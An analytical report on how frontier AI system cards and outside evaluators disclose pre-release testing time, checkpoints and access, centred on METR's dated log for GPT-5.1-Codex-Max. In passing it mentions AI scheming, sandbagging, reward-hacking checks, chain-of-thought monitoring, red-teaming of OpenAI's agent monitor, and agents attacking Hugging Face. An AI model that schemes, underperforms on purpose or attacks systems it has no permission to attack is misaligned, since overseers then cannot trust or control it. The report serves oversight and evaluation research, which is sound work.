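# How AI safety reports disclose testing time and outside evaluators' access before release

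## Who tests a model before release, and what a report can say about the conditions

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the current limit of what such models can do, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Before a company releases one, its staff test it for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and for dangerous behaviour, such as hiding what it has done. Often a few outside organisations, known as external evaluators, also test it. The company then publishes a system card (some developers call it a model card), which describes the tests and the safeguards, and the external evaluators sometimes publish their own reports. These documents consist mostly of results, but how informative a result is depends on the test conditions, especially how long the testers had and which version of the model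 they tested.

### How a release runs

The developer first trains the model on a very large body of text and other data, then trains it further to follow instructions, use tools and refuse some requests. During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints or, in some reports, snapshots. Two checkpoints can differ a good deal, because the later training changes both what the model can do and what it will agree to do. The developer eventually releases a late checkpoint, so testers who started early may have worked on a slightly different model from the one the public gets.

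The developer's staff test during training, running question sets and tasks on successive checkpoints and comparing the scores with the thresholds in the company's safety policy. Outside testers usually start later, but accounts differ on how much later. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company has supported outside evaluations on early checkpoints since GPT-4. In its reply to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI said that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, outside evaluations across the industry often took place on the final checkpoint, shortly before public release. Practice has probably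 varied from model to model, which is one reason for a report to name the checkpoint tested.

System cards are published close to a model's launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* is dated 18 November 2025, and the evaluator METR, which had tested this coding model, published its own report a day later. The outside testing in a system card may have taken place after the public already had access to part of the model. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024 with text output only, and according to the *GPT-4o System Card*, it brought in METR and Apollo Research after that launch.

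Outsiders can contribute to a safety assessment without running tests. OpenAI describes three kinds of outside work. In an independent evaluation, an outside team applies its own methods to the model. In a methodology review, outsiders check the developer's experiments. OpenAI chose a review for gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download, because the key experiment (fine-tuning the model to be as dangerous as possible) needed infrastructure that few outside the big laboratories have. Over several weeks, the reviewers read the results and recommended changes, some of which OpenAI adopted. In expert probing, specialists try out their own scenarios and fill in a survey. For GPT-5, biologists judged how much the model's guidance would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

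### The outside testers and their access

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit best known for measuring the length of tasks that models can complete on their own. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tests models' practical knowledge of virology and related fields. Irregular is a security company that assesses models' skill at cyberattacks. The British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that do similar work and can also draw on classified knowledge of threats. Both began as "AI Safety Institutes".

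Developers have mostly given outside evaluators access voluntarily. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on how third parties could assess AI companies, notes that access is still at the developer's discretion and is often limited to sending queries and reading outputs. Of the fifteen reports dated between March 2023 and September 2026 on METR's list of its model evaluations, METR marks twelve as partnerships with the developer, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba (maker of Qwen), which METR tested without any company involvement.

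Payment seems a smaller concern than the selection of evaluators. METR accepts no payment for this work, although it does take free access and usage credits. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that no payment depends on the result. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that experts consulted by Reuters questioned the evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

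Outside testing of this kind goes back to early 2023, when OpenAI and Anthropic let METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), test pre-release versions of GPT-4 and Claude. METR later wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that these were informal pilots under a non-disclosure agreement and should not be called audits. By 2024, critics were complaining that the laboratories hardly used outside evaluators before release. METR's list has no report between March 2023 and August 2024, which fits the complaint.

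In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to a different arrangement, in which outside evaluators are embedded in the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. According to the Reuters story, the team has six people, with company hardware and office space. A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. These evaluators study how a company trains, monitors and uses its models internally, so their work can continue after a model is released.

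### Why the conditions change the meaning of a result

A capability test records what the model did under the conditions that the testers arranged. Whether it could have done more is a separate question, and the work of answering it goes by the name of elicitation. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists five methods:

- rewriting the prompts;
- adjusting settings such as temperature, which governs how varied the outputs are;
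- fine-tuning, or extra training on the kind of task in question;
- getting round the developer's safeguards;
- building a scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and act over many steps.

AISI conceded that it was still far from being able to claim that its testers could get as much out of a model as a well-motivated user might. It also tunes its prompts on separate tasks from the ones it scores, because testers who use the same tasks for both will overestimate the model's abilities.

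The scaffold alone can change a result substantially. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes with METR's own scaffold. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human needs. With OpenAI's Codex scaffold, the estimate for the same model was below an hour. The ratio between the two estimates is rough because METR could not run both scaffolds on exactly the same tasks.

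Refusals also distort results. SecureBio compared an OpenAI pre-release checkpoint with other models on two biology tests. Two of the others, Opus 4 and GPT 5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the questions but did better than the checkpoint on the ones they answered, so raw scores would have greatly understated their ability. Evaluators therefore ask for a helpful-only model, a version that answers even harmful requests. AISI wants this version to measure capability and the version the public will get to judge the safeguards.

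In AISI's plan for its own testing, automated tests take a few days, or about one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. AISI rates their accuracy as low and has low confidence that they reach the model's best performance. If the results are surprising, staff spend another one to two weeks on manual elicitation, new attack strategies and some red-teaming, in which experts try to draw out harmful behaviour themselves. Full red-teaming, and studies that compare people working with and without the model, take several weeks.

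After three days of testing, "no dangerous capability found" means, at best, that the automated tests raised no alarm, while after a month it can mean that specialists tried hard to produce the capability and failed. A tester with three days may also see a worrying sign and have no time to follow it up, which defeats the purpose of running quick tests first. It is not yet known how often the quick tests miss what the slow ones would catch, which AISI calls "a key open scientific question".

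### Eight facts that a full statement would contain

A reader who wants to weigh a test result needs to know the following about it.

1. Who tested: the organisations by name, and the risk that each one examined.

2. The first and last day of access. These dates mark the access window, which may close because the model launches, because findings fall due or because the developer withdraws access, and it helps to know which. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of AI agents in use inside four companies, has its window in the title.

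3. Working time and staff. A three-week window can hold three weeks of a whole team's work or two days of one person's. One line is enough to settle the matter: METR introduces a 2026 exercise by stating that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents.

4. Which checkpoint the testers had, and how it differs from the released one. A label such as SecureBio's "Pre-Release Checkpoint 2" covers half of this. The other half has to come from the developer, since an outside tester usually cannot see what changed afterwards.

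5. The interface and its limits. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes black-box access (inputs and outputs only), grey-box access (some internals, or fine-tuning) and white-box access (all internals). It also warns that caps on the number of queries can leave testers with too few results for statistical significance. Small details count here. The interface through which METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max lacked an option that its scaffold normally uses, so each step consumed more tokens (the units of text that a model processes), and METR raised its budget to 32 million tokens per attempt to compensate.

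6. What the developer told the testers. For the same evaluation METR relied on a table of developer assurances, statements by OpenAI that it had no means of checking. One was that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before its answer. METR wrote plainly that it had not verified the statements and assumed they were true.

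7. Who could review or block publication. METR (2026), in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, put this at the top of the page: OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. A footnote adds that METR made no changes to its conclusions as a result.

8. What the testers left undone for lack of time. This is the easiest fact to omit, since only the testers know what they had planned. Apollo Research has promised to include it in the reports on its work inside OpenAI; its terms, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes, commit it to listing the questions it could not assess. The reason for a gap belongs there too. METR put its imperfect scaffold comparison down to infrastructure, and more days might not have cured that.

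The dates, the working time, the checkpoint and the unfinished work matter just as much for the developer's own staff as for outsiders, who have the least control over their conditions. Staff have better access and already know what the company knows, but they face the same launch date and cannot test the launch version before it exists. OpenAI gave 10 March 2023 as the date of its internal adversarial testing of GPT-4's launch version, four days before the release, and added that it had tested several similar versions in the run-up. Readers need the date to see how close to the release OpenAI tested the launch version, and they need the mention of similar versions to see that testing had begun earlier.

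## How testing time is counted

Two people can correctly report two days or fifteen days of testing from the same evaluation record, depending on when they start and stop counting. At least five ways of counting make sense, and they measure different things.

- Days from first access to release. The clock starts when the evaluator can first query any checkpoint and stops when the developer launches the model. This is the ceiling on testing before release, and it includes days spent waiting, writing and having drafts reviewed.
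- Days from first access to first findings. The clock stops earlier, when the evaluator sends the developer preliminary results. Whatever remains before the launch is the time the developer had to react.
- Days on the final checkpoint. The clock starts when the evaluator receives the version that the developer goes on to release. The count can be zero.
- Days of valid data collection. Only days that produced results the evaluator still stands behind go into this count. A bug or a superseded checkpoint can wipe out most of a window.
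- Working days. These are the weekdays inside any of the periods above. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses this unit, with a benchmark of at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

Working days still measure calendar time, not staff time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* links the two by assuming that an evaluator's staffing stays the same however long the access window is, so longer access means more expert hours. That assumption is reasonable enough for comparing long and short windows in general, but less useful for interpreting a specific report that doesn't give the staffing.

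The same dates can produce counts that differ by a day. Testing from 2 to 9 April, for example, lasts seven days if one subtracts the dates and eight if both the first and last days count. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list of published access times by the Substack writer miclchen, uses both methods. It gives eight days for SecureBio's work on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which ran from 2 to 9 April, and twelve for METR's access to OpenAI's o1-mini, which ran from 28 August to 9 September 2024. (An AI model did the research for the list, and miclchen spot-checked it and advises readers to consult the original sources.) A one-day difference matters little over a month, but it is a seventh of a week. It may also explain why *Expanding External Access* gives the length of outside testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as less than a week in a footnote and one week in the main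 text.

### METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

Most reports say how long testing lasted but don't give dates. METR published a dated log for OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so a reader can work out nearly every count of testing time.

METR received an early checkpoint on Tuesday 4 November 2025. A day later it got access that displayed the model's reasoning, and it sent OpenAI a list of questions about the model. OpenAI answered the most important ones on the 10th. METR received a second checkpoint on Friday the 7th, and on the 11th it learned that it should treat this checkpoint as final. On the 12th it learned that a bug might have affected the second checkpoint and the results from it, and that it should ideally run its evaluations again. On Friday the 14th METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report to review. OpenAI launched the model on Wednesday 19 November, the date on its *Building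 more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025), and METR published its report the same day.

The table subtracts the dates for calendar days and includes both ends for weekdays.

| Count | From | To | Calendar days | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First access to release | 4 Nov | 19 Nov | 15 | 12 |
| First access to first findings | 4 Nov | 14 Nov | 10 | 9 |
| Final checkpoint in hand, to the draft | 7 Nov | 14 Nov | 7 | 6 |
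| Final checkpoint known to be final, to the draft | 11 Nov | 14 Nov | 3 | 4 |
| After the bug notice, to the draft | 12 Nov | 14 Nov | 2 | 3 |

METR and OpenAI's system card both give the testing time as "two weeks", but no row comes to exactly fourteen days. METR seems more likely to have meant the period from the Tuesday of one week to the Friday of the next, because the log stops at the draft and most people in an office would call that period two weeks. It may instead have meant the fifteen days from first access to release, which is the row closest to fourteen. The phrase is accurate on either reading, but both periods are much longer than the time METR spent with the checkpoint that OpenAI released.

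For the first four of the seven days on that checkpoint, METR had two checkpoints and had not been told which was final, so it could not know which to prioritize. The bug notice then put the results from those days in doubt. METR doesn't describe the bug, but it states that it collected the results in its report after the notice, except where the report clearly refers to an early checkpoint.

This leaves two days of valid data collection before the draft. METR may have kept running tests for the finished report while OpenAI reviewed the draft, and the log has no date for the last run, so the total was between two and seven days.

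### Which results rest on which days

Under METR's rule, the main result comes from the period after the notice. It is a time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes, with a companion figure of about 30 minutes for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. The same period produced 385 attempts, which METR screened for cheating, at tasks from its two harder collections. These are HCAST, which covers software, security and general reasoning, and RE-Bench, which covers AI research and engineering.

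Other findings combine results from both periods. METR gave the model two long projects, a program that tells people when and where to stargaze and a text-based adventure game, and estimated that each would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. It reports that the model failed all five attempts at each project, three by an early checkpoint and two by the final one. Combining the results matters little here because every attempt failed, but if only some had succeeded, a reader would want separate results for each checkpoint.

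The reasoning transcripts also came from different checkpoints. METR examined 81 of them for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming or tampering with the tests, and 11 were from an early checkpoint.

METR used only the early checkpoint for one piece of work. It read many of that checkpoint's failed attempts to find out whether the model or the task was at fault, and it identified several faulty tasks. The early checkpoint served this purpose about as well as the final one would have, because whether a task is badly specified does not depend on which model attempts it.

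Two days for a headline result is perhaps less alarming than it sounds, because METR had its task collections ready and computers can run many attempts at once. AISI plans on a few days for automated tests. METR had also spent the previous week with a close relative of the model, so it had seen how such a model fails on these tasks. Counting only the valid days therefore understates what METR knew when it wrote the draft, while counting from first access overstates how long it had to measure the released model. Two days would be a more serious limit on anything METR had to invent or adapt after seeing the results.

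OpenAI's system card is harder to read correctly without the log. The log shows that METR had the finished version for seven days before the draft and twelve before the launch, and some of the evidence came from that version's predecessor. The card gives two weeks for METR's work and says METR did it on the "locked checkpoint", meaning the finished version, so a reader would naturally conclude that METR spent two weeks testing that version.

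OpenAI makes the same statement about the locked checkpoint for Irregular's cyberattack tests, but gives no duration. It adds that "in the time given" Irregular could not experiment much with compaction, which lets the model keep working after it has filled its context window (the amount of text it can handle at once). If Irregular received the locked checkpoint on the same day as METR, it had less than two weeks before the launch, but this is a guess based on METR's log because OpenAI doesn't give Irregular's dates.

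### Fifteen days or three weeks for o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. In their system card, OpenAI (2025) states that METR's work "spanned 15 days". METR wrote in its report on the models, as quoted by miclchen, that it did the work "over only three weeks", which appears to be six days longer.

The simplest explanation is that both figures describe the same period, since three working weeks contain fifteen working days. OpenAI may have counted weekdays where METR counted weeks. Neither quotation confirms this, and OpenAI gives no start or end date for its figure.

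The gap could have other causes. METR may have included time for analysis and writing that OpenAI left out. Models tested in the same exercise can also arrive on different dates. In 2024, METR had twelve days with o1-mini but only six with o1-preview, because o1-preview arrived later and testing of both ended on the same day. If o3 and o4-mini also arrived on different dates, the length of the exercise would depend on which date it was counted from.

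I don't think the mismatch is evidence that either organisation misreported.

A difference of this size is expected when two parties round the same period differently. Readers cannot tell from either figure how long METR spent on the models that OpenAI released. Outside assessors did get the final launch candidates, but OpenAI writes that METR evaluated "earlier checkpoints", so METR's published results may not be based on any testing of the final versions.

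### Four weeks' access and three weeks' work on GPT-5

OpenAI states in the GPT-5 system card that METR's work spanned three weeks, and miclchen quotes METR as giving the same length. The four-week figure comes from miclchen's timeline, in which METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results 22 days later, on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August, 28 days after METR's first access. Both figures are correct, but quoting the longer one as testing time adds almost a week.

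METR had 17 weekdays from first access to preliminary results, counting both ends, and 20 from first access to the eve of the release. The choice of end date matters more when counting weekdays, because only the longer count reaches the European code's benchmark of 20 business days.

The last six days may have been spent on review and revision, as the five days after the draft apparently were for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. As miclchen points out, it is unclear whether METR could still query GPT-5 during that time. Those were the only days when OpenAI could have acted on METR's preliminary results before the launch. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI relays METR's remark that the best time to add mitigations would already have passed if METR had found significant risks.

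An earlier start would leave more time for a response, but *Expanding External Access* points out that a model may change significantly during the 20 business days before release, so an evaluator who starts early may be testing something too different from the released version. Testing time counted from first access can therefore be long even when testing time on the final checkpoint is short, and a report that gives only the first figure will look better than one that gives only the second.

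### The dates that would settle it

Eight dates would let a reader compute all of these counts:

1. the day the evaluator could first query any checkpoint;
2. the day each later checkpoint arrived, with a note of which one the developer released;
3. the day the evaluator learned which checkpoint was final;
4. the day of any notice that cast doubt on earlier results, and whether the evaluator then started again;
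5. the day of the last test run that the report uses;
6. the day the evaluator sent the developer its first findings;
7. the day access ended;
8. the day of release.

The lead time runs from the first date to the last, and the time to first findings runs from the first to the sixth. The time on the final checkpoint runs from the second to the fifth. Valid data collection runs from the fourth to the fifth, or from the first to the fifth if nothing went wrong. Readers can count the weekdays in each period with a calendar.

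METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covers the first four and the sixth in eight short entries, and the release date is public. The log doesn't date the last run or the end of access, so the valid data collection can only be narrowed to between two and seven days. It also doesn't include staff time, which can't be calculated from dates.

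## What published reports have stated about testing time

Developers that publish a figure for outside testing time usually give it in one sentence of a long system card, and the figure may cover only one of several evaluators. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI states Apollo Research's testing time in days but gives no figure for UK AISI.

miclchen's AI-researched list collects many of these sentences, but its quotations are weaker evidence than the documents themselves. Three system cards give figures directly: Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In the table, the last column names the developer where the figure comes from one of these cards and miclchen where it comes from the list.

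| Model and release | Outside tester | Stated time | What the time covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Feb 2024 | Unnamed groups | "a number of weeks" | Access | miclchen |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | OpenAI's red-teamers | Early March to late June 2024 | Whole campaign, partly after launch | miclchen |
| o1-mini and o1-preview, 12 Sept 2024 | METR | 12 days and 6 days | First access to end of testing | miclchen |
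| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Feb 2025 | METR | One week | Most of the work | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, Feb 2025 | METR | 7 days | Access to an earlier checkpoint | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, Apr 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | The work, as OpenAI and METR each put it | miclchen |
| GPT-5, 7 Aug 2025 | METR | Three weeks | The evaluation | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 Sept 2025 | UK AISI | From 22 Sept | First access, no end date | Anthropic |
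| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 19 Nov 2025 | METR | Two weeks | The evaluation | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 Nov 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days from 13 Nov | Testing | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | One week | Access window, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 Feb 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Unclear, since the list does not quote the sentence | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | One week | Access window | miclchen |
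| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | From 24 Jan | First checkpoint, no end date | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, 23 Apr 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 Apr | Testing of two checkpoints | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 5, 24 July 2026 | UK AISI | None given | – | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Trajectory Labs | About 100 hours | Working time on safeguards | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10a Labs | About 16 hours | Working time on safeguards | Anthropic |
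| GPT-6 Astra, 3 Sept 2026 | Apollo Research | Three days | Testing period | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI | "limited", no figure | – | OpenAI |

### What the figures cover

The two earliest entries are hard to compare with the rest. OpenAI's red-teamers tested a series of GPT-4o checkpoints from early March to late June 2024, so roughly ten weeks of testing came before the 13 May launch and six after it. miclchen points out that OpenAI doesn't state how long any individual had access, and someone who joined in May might have had only a few days before the launch. For GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that it began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, seven months before the release, but didn't say when they got access to the model.

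Google wrote that outside groups had black-box access to a February 2024 checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks". The list also dates the model to February 2024, so some of those weeks probably came after Google announced it.

Several of the testing times reported from February 2025 onward are about a week, but they measure different things. METR had seven days of access to a non-final checkpoint of GPT-4.5. It wrote that it did most of its reported work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a single week. CAISI's week with Claude Opus 4.5 included at least two or three days of red-teaming. This is one of the few entries that separate the access window from the time spent on a particular kind of work, and it suggests the most demanding work may have filled less than half of the window.

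SecureBio finished eight days of testing GPT-5.5 on 9 April 2026, two weeks before OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) was published. This left OpenAI more time to respond than most evaluators' dates allow, but SecureBio's results could not cover any changes OpenAI made to the model in those two weeks. The card's table of contents also lists CAISI, UK AISI and Irregular as outside evaluators, but includes a duration only for SecureBio.

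UK AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a Monday, and Anthropic released the model the following Monday. AISI had at most five weekdays and a weekend to test the model and write up its findings for the card. Anthropic acknowledges that it asked for these findings "on fairly short notice". AISI described its work as a preliminary exploration. It relied partly on a testing tool that Anthropic had shared before publishing it, which probably saved several days of setup. These dates fit the figure of under a week in *Expanding External Access*, but readers cannot check that figure for Apollo because Anthropic doesn't say when Apollo received the model.

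AISI began testing Claude Opus 4.5 on Thursday 13 November 2025 and continued for eight days, finishing on the 20th or 21st. Anthropic launched the model on Monday the 24th, so it had a weekend and at most one working day to act on AISI's last results. For Opus 4.6, launched ten weeks later, AISI had three working days and CAISI again had a week. Apollo received one checkpoint on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on the Monday, ten days before the launch. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that its actual testing time was shorter than these dates suggest, and it gave no formal assessment of the model.

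The card for Opus 5 describes AISI's work twice, first on cyberattacks and later on alignment, which means roughly whether a model acts as its developers intend. Anthropic gives no dates or duration in either place. It does reproduce AISI's statement that each attempt on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for the model to break into, had a budget of 100 million tokens. AISI added that a higher limit would probably have improved the results. A token budget shows how hard AISI pushed the model, which a number of days would not, but it doesn't show whether AISI's staff had time to study the failed attempts and try again.

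Anthropic reports the hours that two companies spent trying to get around the safeguards on Opus 5. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one of the example attack tasks, using a prompt tailored to that task. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and completed none. Hours are more useful than calendar days here because readers can see that Trajectory Labs worked about six times as long. A hundred hours could be one person's work for two and a half weeks or five people's for half a week, but the difference doesn't matter for most purposes.

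Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra. For two of them, it had high-throughput access to a checkpoint whose chain of thought it could see. OpenAI doesn't explain what access Apollo had on the third. Three days was enough for Apollo to run the model on one simulated research task 10,000 times under normal conditions and another 20,000 times as a control. UK AISI had a "limited amount of testing time", of unspecified length, and finished four tests of how easy it would be to monitor the model. It did not manage to complete the tests that required the model to work over many steps.

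### Models without a figure

A blank in the record can mean that a report omits the information, that nobody has checked it, or that the evaluator had no access. The entry for AISI's work on Opus 5 is blank because Anthropic describes the tests in detail but leaves out the dates. The entry for Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, is blank for a similar reason. OpenAI reports that Gray Swan tried 1,810 attacks on Astra but not how long the testing took.

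The table has no rows for Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3 and later Gemini models, xAI's Grok, Meta's Muse Spark or any Chinese model. Their absence is not evidence that the developers' reports omit testing time. miclchen included only models with a published figure and warned that many others had outside testing of undisclosed length. An AI model could also have missed a relevant sentence. The list could not have included GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 or Opus 5.5 because they came out after its last entry.

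Outside evaluators tested some of these models. In the Opus 5 card, AISI compares Opus 5 with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview and mentions having tested Mythos 5 earlier.

METR tested open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba without the companies' involvement, so it presumably started after the models were released. If so, METR had no access before release, and the developers could not limit how long it had access afterwards. A long evaluation of this kind can be thorough, but it comes too late to change the decision to release.

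Outside testing time before release can also be zero for a closed model. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Unless a system card states such a refusal, readers cannot tell whether the developer refused testing or left out the length of a test.

### What reports state about internal testing

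Anthropic writes that it ran most of the evaluations of Opus 5 itself. It bases its final risk decision on the results of the release candidate (the version it intends to ship) and on the trend across earlier checkpoints. Its account of the process does not include how many days any of this took.

Published reports sometimes give time figures for internal work, usually for small parts of it. OpenAI, for example, gave a single date for its testing of GPT-4's launch version. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used AI models to summarize a portion of the model's behaviour in late training and to rate the summaries for warning signs. Its staff then read the resulting transcripts, and a few others, "over several hours". Staff also used early checkpoints of the model for their ordinary tasks during training and reported hundreds of observations, but Anthropic doesn't say how many weeks this lasted.

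The Astra card allows a rougher estimate of testing time. OpenAI built a new test after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The test gives the model an extremely hard hacking problem alongside an easier target that it has no permission to attack. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, so it designed, ran and analysed the test in under two months. It built two other tests of whether the model respects restrictions after Astra had finished training. The card does not state whether OpenAI had days or weeks to study the results of these three tests. OpenAI also introduced an initial period of restricted deployment before allowing wide internal use, but the card does not state its length.

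OpenAI kept revising the card after the launch. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because of a misconfiguration in the original evaluation, and added results from updated versions of its alignment tests. Longer testing before release might have exposed the misconfiguration, but people also miss such mistakes when they have plenty of time.

Reports disclose the amount of testing much more often than how long it took. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's work to see how Astra would handle them. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. Anthropic ran about 3,200 automated audit sessions on Opus 5. None of these numbers can be converted into days, because the same amount of testing can take very different lengths of time. For example, Anthropic's tests with ExploitBench, a benchmark on attacking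 flaws in browser software, cover 41 vulnerabilities with five attempts at each, and each attempt can last up to 12 hours. If every attempt ran to the limit, the set would take more than 100 days run one after another, or half a day run all at once. The 12-hour limit applies to the model's time, not the testers'.

According to miclchen's quotation from the GPT-5 system card, Microsoft's AI Red Team spent several weeks testing multiple checkpoints, with more than 70 experts. This is one of the few statements that give both a rough duration and the number of testers, and it describes one of the largest efforts in the list. Because Microsoft is OpenAI's biggest investor, miclchen doesn't count it as an independent third party.

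Developers may leave out internal testing time partly because it has no natural start date. If staff test every checkpoint from the start of training, internal testing lasts as long as training does, and the number means little. It is easier to measure the time from when staff first had the release candidate to when the model launched, because the developer knows both dates. That is also the only period in which anyone could test what the public would get. Anthropic does not include that number in its account of the Opus 5 process, nor does OpenAI in its account of Astra's alignment tests.

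### Three system cards against the eight facts

The table below uses the eight facts listed earlier to compare how three system cards describe outside alignment tests. The cards for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 are recent and come from different developers. The third, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, is ten months older than the Opus 5 card and shows how one developer's practice has changed. For Astra, the scores also cover AISI's tests of how easily people could monitor the model.

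| Fact | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tested | Yes: UK AISI, Apollo | Yes: UK AISI | Yes: UK AISI, Apollo |
| First and last day | Length only, for Apollo | No | First day only, for UK AISI |
| Working time and staff | No | No | No |
| Checkpoint, and difference from release | Partly: "near-final", for Apollo | Partly: "pre-release" | Yes |
| Interface and limits | Partly: access to reasoning | Yes | No |
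| What the developer told testers | No | No | No |
| Who could review or block findings | No | Partly: findings verbatim | No |
| What testers left undone | Yes, for UK AISI | Partly: gaps in coverage | Partly: findings "preliminary" |

Anthropic disclosed less about testing dates for Opus 5 than for Sonnet 4.5, but more about how outside evaluators accessed the model. The Opus 5 card includes AISI's statement that it had the model's full chain of thought, ran the model at a high reasoning setting and tested it without external safety classifiers (separate programs that block harmful exchanges). The Sonnet 4.5 card has nothing comparable in its section on outside testing.

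Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.5 is clearer than its later card for Opus 5 about whether the tested model matched the released one. In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic reported no significant differences between the tested snapshots and the released model on the dimensions it or the outside testers studied. The Opus 5 card makes a similar statement about Anthropic's tests of safeguards but doesn't repeat it beside AISI's alignment results.

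OpenAI gives the most information of the three about unfinished work. It reports that AISI could not complete its multi-step tests of Astra and was still running follow-up experiments, and that limited time had reduced the depth of the analysis. Because a company has little commercial reason to publish such statements about its own launch, their inclusion is some evidence that OpenAI does not trim evaluators' complaints about time.

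None of the three reports gives the working time or the number of staff for the alignment tests. Anthropic could have given these figures for Opus 5, since its card gives hours for the contractors who attacked the safeguards. But contractors may record their hours simply because they bill for them, which a government institute doesn't do.

The cards almost entirely omit the developer's assurances to its testers and the terms of review. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic states that it reproduces AISI's findings verbatim. This means Anthropic did not reword the text it received, but does not settle whether it could have asked for changes before then. METR publishes both the assurances and the terms of review, which shows that disclosure is possible. This may be easier for METR because it writes its own reports, whereas the findings of AISI and Apollo appear in the developers' cards.

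The list's only entry from a third developer is Google's 2024 sentence about Gemini 1.5 Pro. It identifies the checkpoint by month and states that access was black-box, but it gives the testing time loosely and does not name the testers. Because of its date, it can't represent Google's current reporting.

I would not add up the scores, because a total would give equal weight to naming the testers, which does a developer no harm, and admitting that the testers ran out of time, which might embarrass it.

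### Why the figures do not make a trend

Much of the apparent fall in testing time in the table of durations, from months in 2024 to three days in 2026, comes from differences in what the entries measure. The GPT-4o figure covers a whole group of red-teamers and includes time after the launch, while the Astra figure covers one organisation's tests of one kind of risk. If OpenAI had reported a figure for each GPT-4o tester, as it did for Astra, some of those figures might also have been a few days.

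Six of the table's twenty rows come from METR, which regularly publishes how long it worked. METR has partnered only with OpenAI and Anthropic on its published evaluations, so other developers had less chance of getting into the table, however long their evaluators had. Gaps in a developer's own series can also mislead. Anthropic's cards gave a date or duration for AISI's work on Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but not for Opus 5. The published figures make Anthropic look worse than it deserves if AISI had a month with Opus 5, and better if it had two days.

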